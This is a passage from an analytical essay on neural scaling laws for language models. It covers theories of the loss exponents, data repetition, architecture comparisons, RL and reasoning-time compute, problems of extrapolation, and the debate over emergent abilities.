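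They also split the loss by the number of preceding tokens, n. The curves look quite different, but they nearly coincide after rescaling by powers of n that depend on γ and β. The match visibly worsens when β is set outside its measured range, so γ and β seem to determine how the loss falls at each n as well as how the total loss falls.

One exception is a model with the Llama architecture trained on TinyStories, for which the curves coincide best when β is between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still follows the original prediction. The team does not explain this discrepancy.

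"Nothing fitted" also needs some qualification, because the team estimated γ from the losses of its best-trained models. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, since a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 10³⁹ contexts of ten tokens. For WikiText, only the first three points had settled enough to use. WikiText's correlations also follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond, and the team used the short-range one because the horizons in its experiments fell within that range.

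This bend bears on whether scaling laws are fundamental. If the theory is right, the exponent for WikiText should change once there is enough data to use contexts longer than about 32 tokens. A developer who extrapolated from the early exponent would then make wrong predictions, even if it fit the early data perfectly and neither the network nor the text had changed.

The difference between the two datasets is the strongest support for the summary reading, but it comes from only two datasets. The predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 times their combined error. The measured ranges don't overlap for the five smallest datasets, but they do when all the datasets are included.

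The scale is also small. Even with the most data, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say that whether the horizon still limits the loss at that scale is a pressing question.

### Hilberg's hypothesis and Zipf's law

The assumption that uncertainty falls as a power of context length is older than language models. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg, a German telecommunications engineer, re-examined data that Claude Shannon had published in 1951 on the predictability of English. He proposed that the total unpredictability of a passage of t tokens has the form

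H(t) = h·t + A·t^q, with q between 0 and 1.

Here h is the unpredictability per token that remains no matter how much context a reader has. The other term grows more slowly than the passage's length. Dividing it by t gives the avoidable uncertainty per token, which falls as t^(q−1), so γ is 1 − q.

Hilberg estimated q at 0.5 from passages of no more than about 100 characters. Later researchers ran a compression program on much larger collections of text and got about 0.8, with little variation between languages. With q = 0.8, ten times the context leaves 63 per cent of the avoidable uncertainty.

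In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) tries to derive this form from word frequencies, and then neural scaling from this form. The derivation starts with Zipf's law, in which the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k^α. If α is 1.25, the number of different words in a text of length t grows as t^0.8. Heaps' law describes this slower growth of vocabulary. A text ten times as long contains 6.3 times as many different words, and new words appear at 63 per cent of the earlier rate.

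Dębowski connects vocabulary to unpredictability using an artificial language in which each token pairs an item with one fact about it, such as a numbered door and whether it is open. A reader can't predict the fact when the door first comes up, but knows it from then on. New facts become rarer at the same rate as new items, which gives Hilberg's form with q = 0.8. A model can't predict a fact it hasn't seen in training, so its error falls as new facts become rarer. Michaud and colleagues had used essentially the same process for their quantization model.

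The last step proves a limit on how fast the loss can fall. Under its assumptions, the data exponent can be at most 1 − q and the parameter exponent at most (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.8, these limits are 0.20 and 0.25. Dębowski compares them with Kaplan's exponents of 0.095 and 0.076, which are well below the limits. But Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 and the refitted value of 0.37 both exceed the limit of 0.20.

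That may not refute the theorem. A compression program predicts text less well than a large neural network, so its estimate of q could be too high. The theorem also covers the hardest stretch of test text, and the loss averaged over all the text might fall faster. Still, q = 0.8 doesn't predict the exponents of the best-known language-model fit.

Dębowski's limit and Cagnetta's prediction are compatible. For TinyStories, γ is 0.325, so the limit is also 0.325, and the predicted exponent of 0.185 is below it. A learner may need many examples of a pattern to distinguish it from noise, so it can improve more slowly than the information in the text allows.

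Both derivations trace the exponent to language. If either holds for large models, the relation could still be very reliable for ordinary prose, because the statistics of prose change slowly. It would be less reliable when developers switched to computer code or text written by other models.

### Power laws from data that has none

All these theories derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the power law in the data is necessary. They built a network of 8,192 points with 53,292 links placed at random, giving each point an average of about 13 neighbours. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks on this network, where each step was equally likely to lead to any neighbour.

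This data has no long tail, because the points are about equally common, and a walker's position soon stops depending on where it started. Even so, the loss fell as a power law towards a floor, with a mean exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data.

A power law in data is unsurprising here because counting how often each point follows each other point would solve the task. The excess loss of that method eventually falls as 1/D, at about 49,000/D for this network. The transformers improved somewhat more slowly. The power law in parameters has no such simple explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a power law might develop in the neural network's internal activity, or that larger neural networks make it easier for training to find good solutions.

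They repeated the experiment on other networks. In a scale-free network, a few points have very many links and most have few, so the frequencies of the points do follow a power law.

| Network of points | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random, 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 points | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Random, 50,000 points | 2.44 | 1.36 |

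Adding a long tail hardly changed the data exponent, which counts against the claim that power laws in loss come from such tails. This result doesn't refute Michaud's derivation or the others, since a long tail may be sufficient to produce a power law without being necessary.

The relation keeps the same form after a drastic change in the data, which supports reading scaling laws as fundamental laws. The exponents don't support that reading, since those for parameters alone range from 0.67 to 2.44 and none is close to one-third. Liu and Gore could reasonably object that their theory covers predictions in which one token clearly stands out, whereas each point here has about 13 equally likely successors.

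The exact values of the exponents also depend on training and fitting choices. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the walk results depended on a careful search for good training settings, and that the exponents shifted with the range of points fitted in nearly all their experiments.

### Making language simpler

Barkeshli and colleagues then moved from real text to simpler imitations of it. The simplest was a bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from educational web pages. For more complex imitations, they trained transformers of one and two layers on the same pages and had them generate text. Two-layer transformers learned each kind of text under the same training settings:

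| Training text | Estimated floor of the loss | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer model | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer model | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The floor falls as the text gets richer, because context helps more in predicting the next token. The parameter exponent falls too. Barkeshli and colleagues describe its decline as monotonic, but nearly all of the decline in these runs occurs between bigram text and the output of a one-layer model. Real web pages give the same exponent as the output of a two-layer model.

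Real text has a lower exponent, 0.35, under the standard scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates. The runs in the table instead used maximal update parameterization, which adjusts both to the width of the network. So part of the apparent difference between real and simplified language could come from the training scheme.

Nevertheless, moving from bigram text to richer text changes only the data, and it nearly halves the parameter exponent. The summary reading predicts this kind of change. The geometry of crowded dimensions does not, because it is supposed to give an exponent of about one-third whatever the text, though this claim covers only large, well-trained models.

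The data exponent varies much less. It stays between 0.41 and 0.55, and for each kind of text it changes by 0.05 to 0.09 across model sizes. This result is more favorable to the law reading, even though the values are above one-third.

This result also fits poorly with Cagnetta's theory. In bigram text only the previous token matters, so a model cannot improve by using a longer horizon. Its loss can fall only because it estimates the probabilities of known pairs more accurately. If growing horizons set the exponent for real text, one might expect that exponent to differ much more from the one for bigram text. The two mechanisms may happen to give similar exponents, or a context of only 50 tokens and a single pass through the data may hide the effect of the horizon.

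### Choosing what the model reads

The theories discussed so far assume that more data means more of the same kind of data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They ranked training examples by how useful each was likely to be and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Cagnetta and colleagues credit them with showing, in theory and in practice, that data curation can beat power-law scaling. The experiments were on image classifiers.

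A simple task shows how this is possible. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one number is above or below it. With D random examples, the range where the cut-off could be shrinks to about 2/D, which is a power law. If the learner can instead choose each example at the middle of the remaining range, every example halves it. Twenty chosen examples then narrow the range to about a millionth, which would take about two million random ones.

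The gain may be smaller for language, which involves more than a single cut-off. In the quantization model, most tokens in ordinary text are spent on skills that the network already has. If a developer could supply just enough examples of each skill, the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to D. The relation would still be a power law, but the data exponent would rise from a/(a+1) to a. With a = 0.5, ten times the data would leave 32 per cent of the reducible loss instead of 46. Zhao and Ren's calculation for training text enriched with rare material points in the same direction.

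Curation is an intervention on the data, so it bears directly on Woodward's test. The usual relation between loss and data isn't invariant under changes in how developers select examples. A defender of the law reading can reasonably restrict the law to random samples from a fixed source, but this excludes curation, which developers have strong reasons to do. Curation also requires a larger pool to choose from and a way to know which examples are useful before training on them, so a steeper curve of loss against the number of examples kept may exaggerate how much curation saves.

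### Changing the network or the optimizer

Newer results from Cagnetta and colleagues support Hestness's finding that architecture hardly affects the slope of the learning curve. Their estimates of γ agree across three transformer designs. Mamba, which has no attention, and a method that looks up matching passages in the training text both approach the same curve of loss against context length. The transformers' learning curves are also compatible with a single data exponent for each dataset.

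They take this as a sign of a universality class, though a different kind from Liu and Gore's. In the class they describe, many deep networks share an exponent on any given dataset, but the exponent changes with the dataset. The architecture affects only the coefficient, so this is close to a law for a fixed source of text.

They don't expect every architecture to belong. Shallow networks can't efficiently learn even simple artificial grammars, so their exponents should be worse. Convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can do better than transformers on some artificial languages with a nested structure. Some design might therefore have a larger exponent than transformers, though the result might not hold for real text.

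Barkeshli and colleagues found that depth had little effect on the parameter exponent for web text. Going from two layers to four raised it from 0.35 to 0.39 under the standard training scheme, and from 0.50 to 0.51 under the alternative one. Changing the scheme, together with the batch size and context length, had a larger effect than doubling the depth, so the exponent may depend partly on how a network learns.

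Neither group compared optimizers, since both used AdamW, a standard one. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law in parameters might disappear if someone chose the best possible optimizer and settings separately for every model size. They reason that small networks can often represent a good solution that training fails to find. If so, the curve partly measures how badly present methods train small models.

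The weights of trained networks give a reason to doubt explanations based on the data alone. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) discuss the power laws that appear in these weights in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*. If these power laws came only from the data, different architectures trained on the same data should show similar ones, and they don't. This isn't direct evidence about loss, because a difference in the statistics of the weights need not produce a difference in the scaling exponent.

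### Two exponents for two kinds of shortage

The rival data exponents imply very different returns on more text:

| Basis | Data exponent | Reducible loss left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 0.141 | 72% | 136 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 65% | 42 times |
| Dębowski's limit with q = 0.8 | 0.20 | 63% | 32 times |
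| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 46% | 8 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, simplified and real text | about 0.5 | 32% | 4 times |

Part of the gap probably comes from how the curves were fitted. Cagnetta's theory concerns the reducible loss, but the team estimated γ and the learning-curve exponents by fitting straight lines to the total loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting the irreducible part. As Kaplan's figures showed, this makes exponents too small. If half of the loss over the fitted range were irreducible, the true exponent for TinyStories would be about 0.37 instead of 0.185. Prediction and measurement could still agree, since the omission lowers both, but the comparison with one-third is less secure.

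The theories also differ in what limits the model. Cagnetta's models were trained on a small amount of text, typically for 8 to 20 passes, until further training no longer helped. They were limited by how much could be learned from that text. Liu and Gore describe a model that is trained on plenty of text in a single pass and is limited by the number of steps it needs to learn sharply peaked predictions.

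Both could therefore be right. In a single pass, the amount of text and the number of steps grow together, so the loss might contain a term for each. The term with the smaller exponent would eventually dominate. Suppose the exponents are 0.185 for limited text and 0.333 for limited steps, and the text term starts at a tenth of the size of the steps term. The two terms would be equal only after the data had grown more than five-million-fold. Until then, a developer would see an exponent near one-third and have little warning that returns would diminish.

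An experiment to separate them would need several kinds of text with clearly different values of γ/(2β). Artificial languages are useful for this because researchers can adjust γ and β independently. For each kind of text, the experimenters would publish the predicted exponents before training the same network in two ways. One set of runs would train on new text once, and the other would train repeatedly on a limited text until the loss on unseen text stopped improving. Every fit would include a loss floor.

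If Liu and Gore are right, the single-pass exponent should stay near one-third for every text that requires sharply peaked predictions. The exponent for limited text should follow γ/(2β) from one kind of text to the next if Cagnetta and colleagues are right. If the single-pass exponent also followed γ/(2β), that would seriously weaken the case for one set of exponents shared by all language models. If neither exponent changed between kinds of text, the statistics of language would not explain the curve.

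A smaller test would be to shuffle the order of sentences in ordinary text, which keeps the patterns within each sentence but destroys most of the links between sentences. If Cagnetta's account is right, extra data should soon stop extending the useful context, and the learning curve should bend at a predictable dataset size. The one-third mechanism gives no reason to expect a bend there, since the network would still have to learn sharply peaked predictions.

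## What happens when the training method changes

Even if every kind of text gave the same exponent, that exponent might hold only for one training method. Each change in method is a chance to test whether the older curve still holds. Since 2017 developers have replaced the network design. More recently they have begun to reuse text, train models by trial and error after the models have learned from text, and let them work at length before answering.

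### Reading the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested repeated passes through the same text, whereas Hoffmann's results cover only a single pass. Its models had up to 9 billion parameters and trained on up to 900 billion tokens. At a fixed compute budget, up to four passes gave almost the same loss as training on an equal number of fresh tokens. Each further pass helped less, and eventually more training gave no benefit.

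They kept the two-variable formula and replaced D with an effective amount of data. If a model reads U different tokens once and then repeats them r times, the effective amount is

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

Each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before it:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
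| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Nobody could have found 15.4 by studying single-pass runs, because r is always zero in them. A forecaster who counted repeated tokens as new would have been nearly right at four passes, but at 40 would have overestimated the useful data by a factor of 2.6. Still, the failure was mild, because the old relation needed only one more constant on the data side to account for repetition.

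The result partly supports Liu and Gore's suggestion that models are limited more by training steps than by the amount of text. In the first few passes over the text, a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. But the fortieth pass is worth less than the second, so training steps can't be the only limit.

The value 15.4 may not be the same for every model and training recipe. Cagnetta's models typically stopped improving after 8 to 20 passes through the data, although under the formula another pass would still help. Those models and their datasets were much smaller than the largest in the 2023 experiments.

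### Replacing the network

A better network design can lower the loss curve or make it steeper. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) distinguish these effects by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same loss. The ratio is the same at every scale if the two methods' scaling exponents are equal, but the new method's advantage grows with compute if its exponent is larger.

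They compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading kind of text network before 2017, which reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. As compute C increased, the reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for a modern transformer. Under these fits, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's at equal loss grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so the ratio is multiplied by about 1.9 each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. In the measured range, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

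Most other improvements only lowered the curve. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from the transformer, the exponent fell from 0.093 to 0.089. That difference is larger than the stated errors, but it means the refinements' advantage would grow by only about 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. Changing the optimizer also made little difference.

This counts against Hestness's finding that better architectures don't change the slope. Hestness's team worked before transformers became standard, so it may have compared designs that were too similar. The transformer's exponent also counts against Liu and Gore's prediction of one-sixth, or 0.167, for compute. Porian's team got 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer, compared with about 0.15 for Hoffmann's. Liu and Gore could reply that their theory is about large, well-trained models, and the largest transformer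 here had 29 million parameters.

That small size is the study's main weakness. By the 6ND rule, its largest runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the curves to 1.3 × 10²², a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that all the improvements since 2012 together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula to 230 published models instead of running controlled experiments. It estimated that the transformer contributed a factor of about seven, or roughly 20 per cent of nine years of gains.

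The extrapolated figure is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held at its measured value, the total saving would range from 485 to about 36,000. The gap might also be partly a result of how the models were tuned, as Kaplan's rule for model size was. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search for better settings could improve the LSTM's curve.

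If the difference in exponents is real, an LSTM curve fitted in 2016 could have predicted the performance of larger LSTMs but not of transformers. Small trials of transformers would also have understated their benefit at large scale, because their advantage was modest at small scale. A laboratory that judges new designs by small experiments could therefore reject one whose advantage grows with scale.

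### Training by trial and error

All the curves for language models' loss describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now usually follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers track the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, which can't go above 1.

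Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate near the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. In their runs with the best recipe, B was about 2, which means the model has 90 per cent of its total gain at three times M and 99 per cent at ten times M. Pretraining improves much more slowly and steadily. With Liu and Gore's exponent, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to 68 per cent of its previous value.

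In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They then trained on to 100,000. The pass rate on unseen problems of the same kind stayed close to the prediction and levelled off near 0.65. They also tried the usual form from pretraining, a power law that approaches a limit:

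| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

Someone who applied the pretraining formula to RL would have forecast a perfect score. The formula is partly right, because at high compute the S-curve turns into a power law with a ceiling. A power law fitted only between about 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours gives the correct limit, but by then most of the budget has been spent.

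The S-curve's ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of a single recipe differed by no more than about 0.02. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. So the S-curve predicts how a stable recipe will continue to perform, but it has to be refitted when the recipe changes.

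A doubling of compute is also a short reach. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 went at least ten-thousand-fold beyond the runs it was based on.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two curves can both fit early training so well that nobody can tell which will better predict later results. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted its scores with Khatri's S-curve and with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average. The team then trained to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. A second model, which had 5,000 coding problems added to its 48,000 mathematics problems, levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its scores better. Predictions were accurate on mathematics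 benchmarks but much less reliable on coding and planning.

They also suggest why both curves fit. In their simplified theory, RL mainly changes how often the model chooses each strategy it already has, and over a limited range either formula closely approximates that shift. On this explanation, the curves summarise a causal process, and their fit doesn't justify extending either formula very far. Real models may do more than shift between existing strategies. In 12.7 per cent of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question, though the original model may just use those strategies rarely.

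*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolates further, testing its fitted laws at 10 to 100 times more compute, and argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. In RL, the model's own behaviour produces the training data, so the data change as the model improves, whereas pretraining text stays the same whatever the model learns. This is a good reason to expect less regularity in RL, though some environments may still be regular.

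The pretraining curve is still somewhat useful. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and post-training. They pretrained models on human games, trained them on examples of worked reasoning, and then used RL on puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. With the most RL compute, the models' ranking by pretraining loss matched their ranking by score almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster per tenfold increase in RL compute. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

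The old curve therefore supplied one input to the new one, but Shen and colleagues had to fit the conversion from loss to puzzle score from RL runs. They also couldn't locate the ceiling for most of their models, because their runs ended well before the scores levelled off. They used a straight line instead and treated it as a local trend.

### Thinking for longer

A model can also use more compute after training. Reasoning models do this by writing out a long chain of working before they answer. This differs from making many separate attempts at the same problem.

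When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against compute spent on answering. Each covered a range of about a hundredfold. Accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with more RL compute and from about 20 to 80 per cent with more answering compute, a slope roughly twice as steep. If both lines continued, RL compute would have to increase ten-thousandfold to raise accuracy as much as a hundredfold increase in answering compute. A later chart for o3, the successor to o1, is fairly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute.

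On this evidence, most of the reported gain of early reasoning models came from longer reasoning. RL somewhat improved answers of a fixed length, but its larger effect was to make much longer reasoning useful, about 30 times longer in one comparison. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. RL looked cheap while it was a tiny part of the training bill. Once a company spends as much on RL as on pretraining, increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

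There are several good replies to this argument. The charts come from one company and one kind of test, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of the o1 charts. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the straight lines are probably the middle of an S-curve and will bend. RL methods are also new, and Khatri and colleagues found large differences between training recipes, so the slope for o1 may be a poor guide to later systems.

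The best objection is that the gains from training and from longer reasoning can't be cleanly separated. A model that has never learned to check its work gains little from another 10,000 tokens, so part of the benefit of longer reasoning comes from training. Reasoning length also affects what training achieves. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to 32,000 tokens during RL instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. In the chess experiments, RL lengthened the reasoning and also, on hard puzzles, brought out correct moves to which the model had earlier given almost no probability, along with some wrong ones. Any estimate of the share due to longer reasoning therefore depends on which resource one holds fixed.

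The pretraining formula has no term for answering compute, so it could not have predicted any of this. It also became a worse guide to what companies would build. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. That doesn't contradict the loss formula, since OpenAI had other ways to improve its product, but a forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

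### The extrapolator's circle

This difficulty also arises in medicine. In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel asks when a causal relation found in one population, such as rats, holds in another that researchers can't study directly, such as humans. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* and suggests that many difficulties in language model research are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

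One simple policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they know of no differences between the cases. A forecaster does roughly the same thing when extending a straight line because the trend has been straight so far.

The obvious improvement is to require that the same mechanism operate in both the rats and the target. But checking the mechanism in the target seems to require studying the target, and someone who had done that wouldn't need the evidence from rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Similarly, a laboratory can be sure its scaling curve holds for a run a thousand times larger only by doing that run.

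Steel's solution is to compare the two populations at a few stages of the process rather than at every stage. Researchers work out the steps between cause and effect, judge where the populations are most likely to differ in a way that matters, and compare them there. Late stages are especially useful because differences at earlier stages may show up in them.

His example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats but has not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to it get more cancer, but a trial on humans would be unethical, so researchers had to decide which animal was the better guide. They compared how each species processes the poison. The early chemical steps were similar in all three, but at a later step mice neutralised it much more effectively than rats or humans did. The damage to DNA in human cells in the laboratory also looked more like the damage in rats. The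 researchers could therefore rely on the rat without tracing the full course of the disease in a person.

This works rather well for repeated text. When a model starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text, the gap between its loss on the two grows. Researchers can look for this by training small models on 40 passes through a small dataset, which takes little compute. Large models may memorise sooner, but training models of a few different sizes would reveal this.

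When an architecture is new, it is hard to know which differences to test for. Transformers can look back directly at distant words, whereas an LSTM has to carry them along in its summary, so the two are likely to differ in how well they use distant context. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and their procedure for the LSTM passed corrections back through just 32, so their comparison barely covered the longer contexts where the designs probably differ most. Measuring loss separately for each length of context, as Cagnetta's team did, would be a simple way to see whether the gap widens with distance. That test is easy to propose now that the strengths of transformers are well known, but in 2017 researchers would have had to guess that distant context was the place to look.

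In RL, a problem teaches the model something only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, because when the results are identical there are no better attempts to reinforce. As the model improves, it solves more problems on every attempt, and the remaining problems may be ones it never solves. Engineers can measure the share of problems with mixed results while the score is still rising. If that share is nearing zero, the pass rate should soon level off, even if it still follows a straight line. Cheng's team could have checked the share at step 200 in both of its runs, which might have shown which run was about to flatten. Nobody seems to have tested whether the share can forecast this.

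But Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it acts on. He cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice harvests a year. The project raised incomes at first, but the tighter schedule then made it worthwhile for landowners to rent harvesting machines, and poorer villagers lost the work they had depended on. Even an accurate account of the village before the project could have been wrong afterwards. Each round of RL training similarly changes the attempts from which the next round learns, so a comparison of stages has to be repeated as the model changes.

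The natural way to study longer reasoning is to compare models trained with different amounts of RL at the same token limits. There is some reason to expect further gains from length if the more heavily trained model uses the extra tokens to correct mistakes, but not if it mostly repeats earlier working. The companies that train the largest models have the records for this comparison, but outsiders have had to work from charts without numbers.

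## Whether a forecast of loss is a forecast of capability

The scaling formulas predict only loss, whereas OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show accuracy on mathematics problems, which is closer to what forecasters want to know. The formulas predict that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower loss from 1.95 to 1.89, but nobody can work out from that whether the larger model could pass a chemistry exam or repair a program. A forecaster also needs a relation between loss and performance on particular tasks, and researchers disagree about whether a stable one exists.

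### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that people often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law in compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls.

They argue that experiments can refute the weak hypothesis, because loss might stop falling or follow some other curve. But the weak hypothesis matters little by itself, since people care about loss mainly because they expect lower loss to bring greater ability. The strong hypothesis does matter, but they think no experiment can refute it in its present form. Its supporters expect abilities to appear suddenly and at unpredictable scales, so they don't commit to which ability will appear or when. If a larger model gains no new ability, supporters can always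 expect one from the next model.

Supporters have a reason to expect abilities to appear. A model can't rely on memory to predict text it hasn't seen, so it has to find compact regularities. The most compact description of the text may be a model of the world that produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis and mention some evidence for it, such as a network that played Othello using an internal representation of the board. They add that researchers have hardly studied how the complexity of what a network learns changes during training.

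Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the weak hypothesis an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but the exponents in Kaplan's 2020 paper, which they cite in support, are all below 0.1. Subtracting a floor from the loss would raise those exponents, so anyone stating the hypothesis has to specify whether it concerns total loss or loss above the floor.

The strong hypothesis is easier to repair. A prediction that names a test, a score and a compute budget can be proven wrong, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register such predictions before an experiment. The two also doubt that the tests measure the right thing. People's scores on many reasoning tests rise and fall together, so psychologists can treat them as signs of a common ability, but nobody has shown this for language models. This is a serious problem for forecasts of general intelligence, but less so for forecasts of whether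 a model will pass a particular test.

A broader sceptical argument from 2024, based on the same gap between loss and ability, is that no regularity like the scaling laws governs the appearance of new abilities. If language models can do only the kinds of task that their training data contain, more data will eventually stop helping. Progress might level off without warning, as processor speeds did in the 2000s and aircraft speeds did in the 1970s after long growth.

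The point about loss still holds, but later results have weakened the doubt about unfamiliar tasks. In 2024 language models did poorly on tests of how efficiently they learn new kinds of task, such as the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, reported a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Developers had meanwhile added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so this doesn't show that larger pretraining runs alone would have been enough.

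### What a small fall in loss is worth

Under the scaling relations, loss falls slowly as parameters and compute increase. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that with Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The exponent for compute, after Kaplan's correction for batch size, is 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy.

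These figures look worse than they need to because they include the loss that no model can remove. By one estimate, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. A 70-fold increase lowers the total loss by about 19 per cent with Kaplan's exponent, or roughly halves the reducible loss with Liu and Gore's.

Users noticed a large improvement each time, which they couldn't have predicted from either percentage. Poor returns in loss can therefore accompany good returns in capability or revenue. But an investor who relies on this is betting that the relation between loss and capability will hold, as well as the scaling laws. Developers also can't multiply their compute by 70 many more times.

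### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Some abilities did not seem to improve along with the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models performed no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

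On an arithmetic test, the GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models scored near zero until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families scored no better than chance with around 10²² operations of training compute, but well above chance with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of word meanings, at every model size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training compute as the largest GPT-3. Extrapolating from GPT-3's flat scores would therefore have given the wrong forecast, even though there was a plausible explanation for why the scores would stay flat.

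Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower these thresholds. They also warned that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers could make gradual progress look like a jump.

### How the choice of metric can make a jump

In 2023 that warning became the main objection to emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

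Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 3 | 4.5% |
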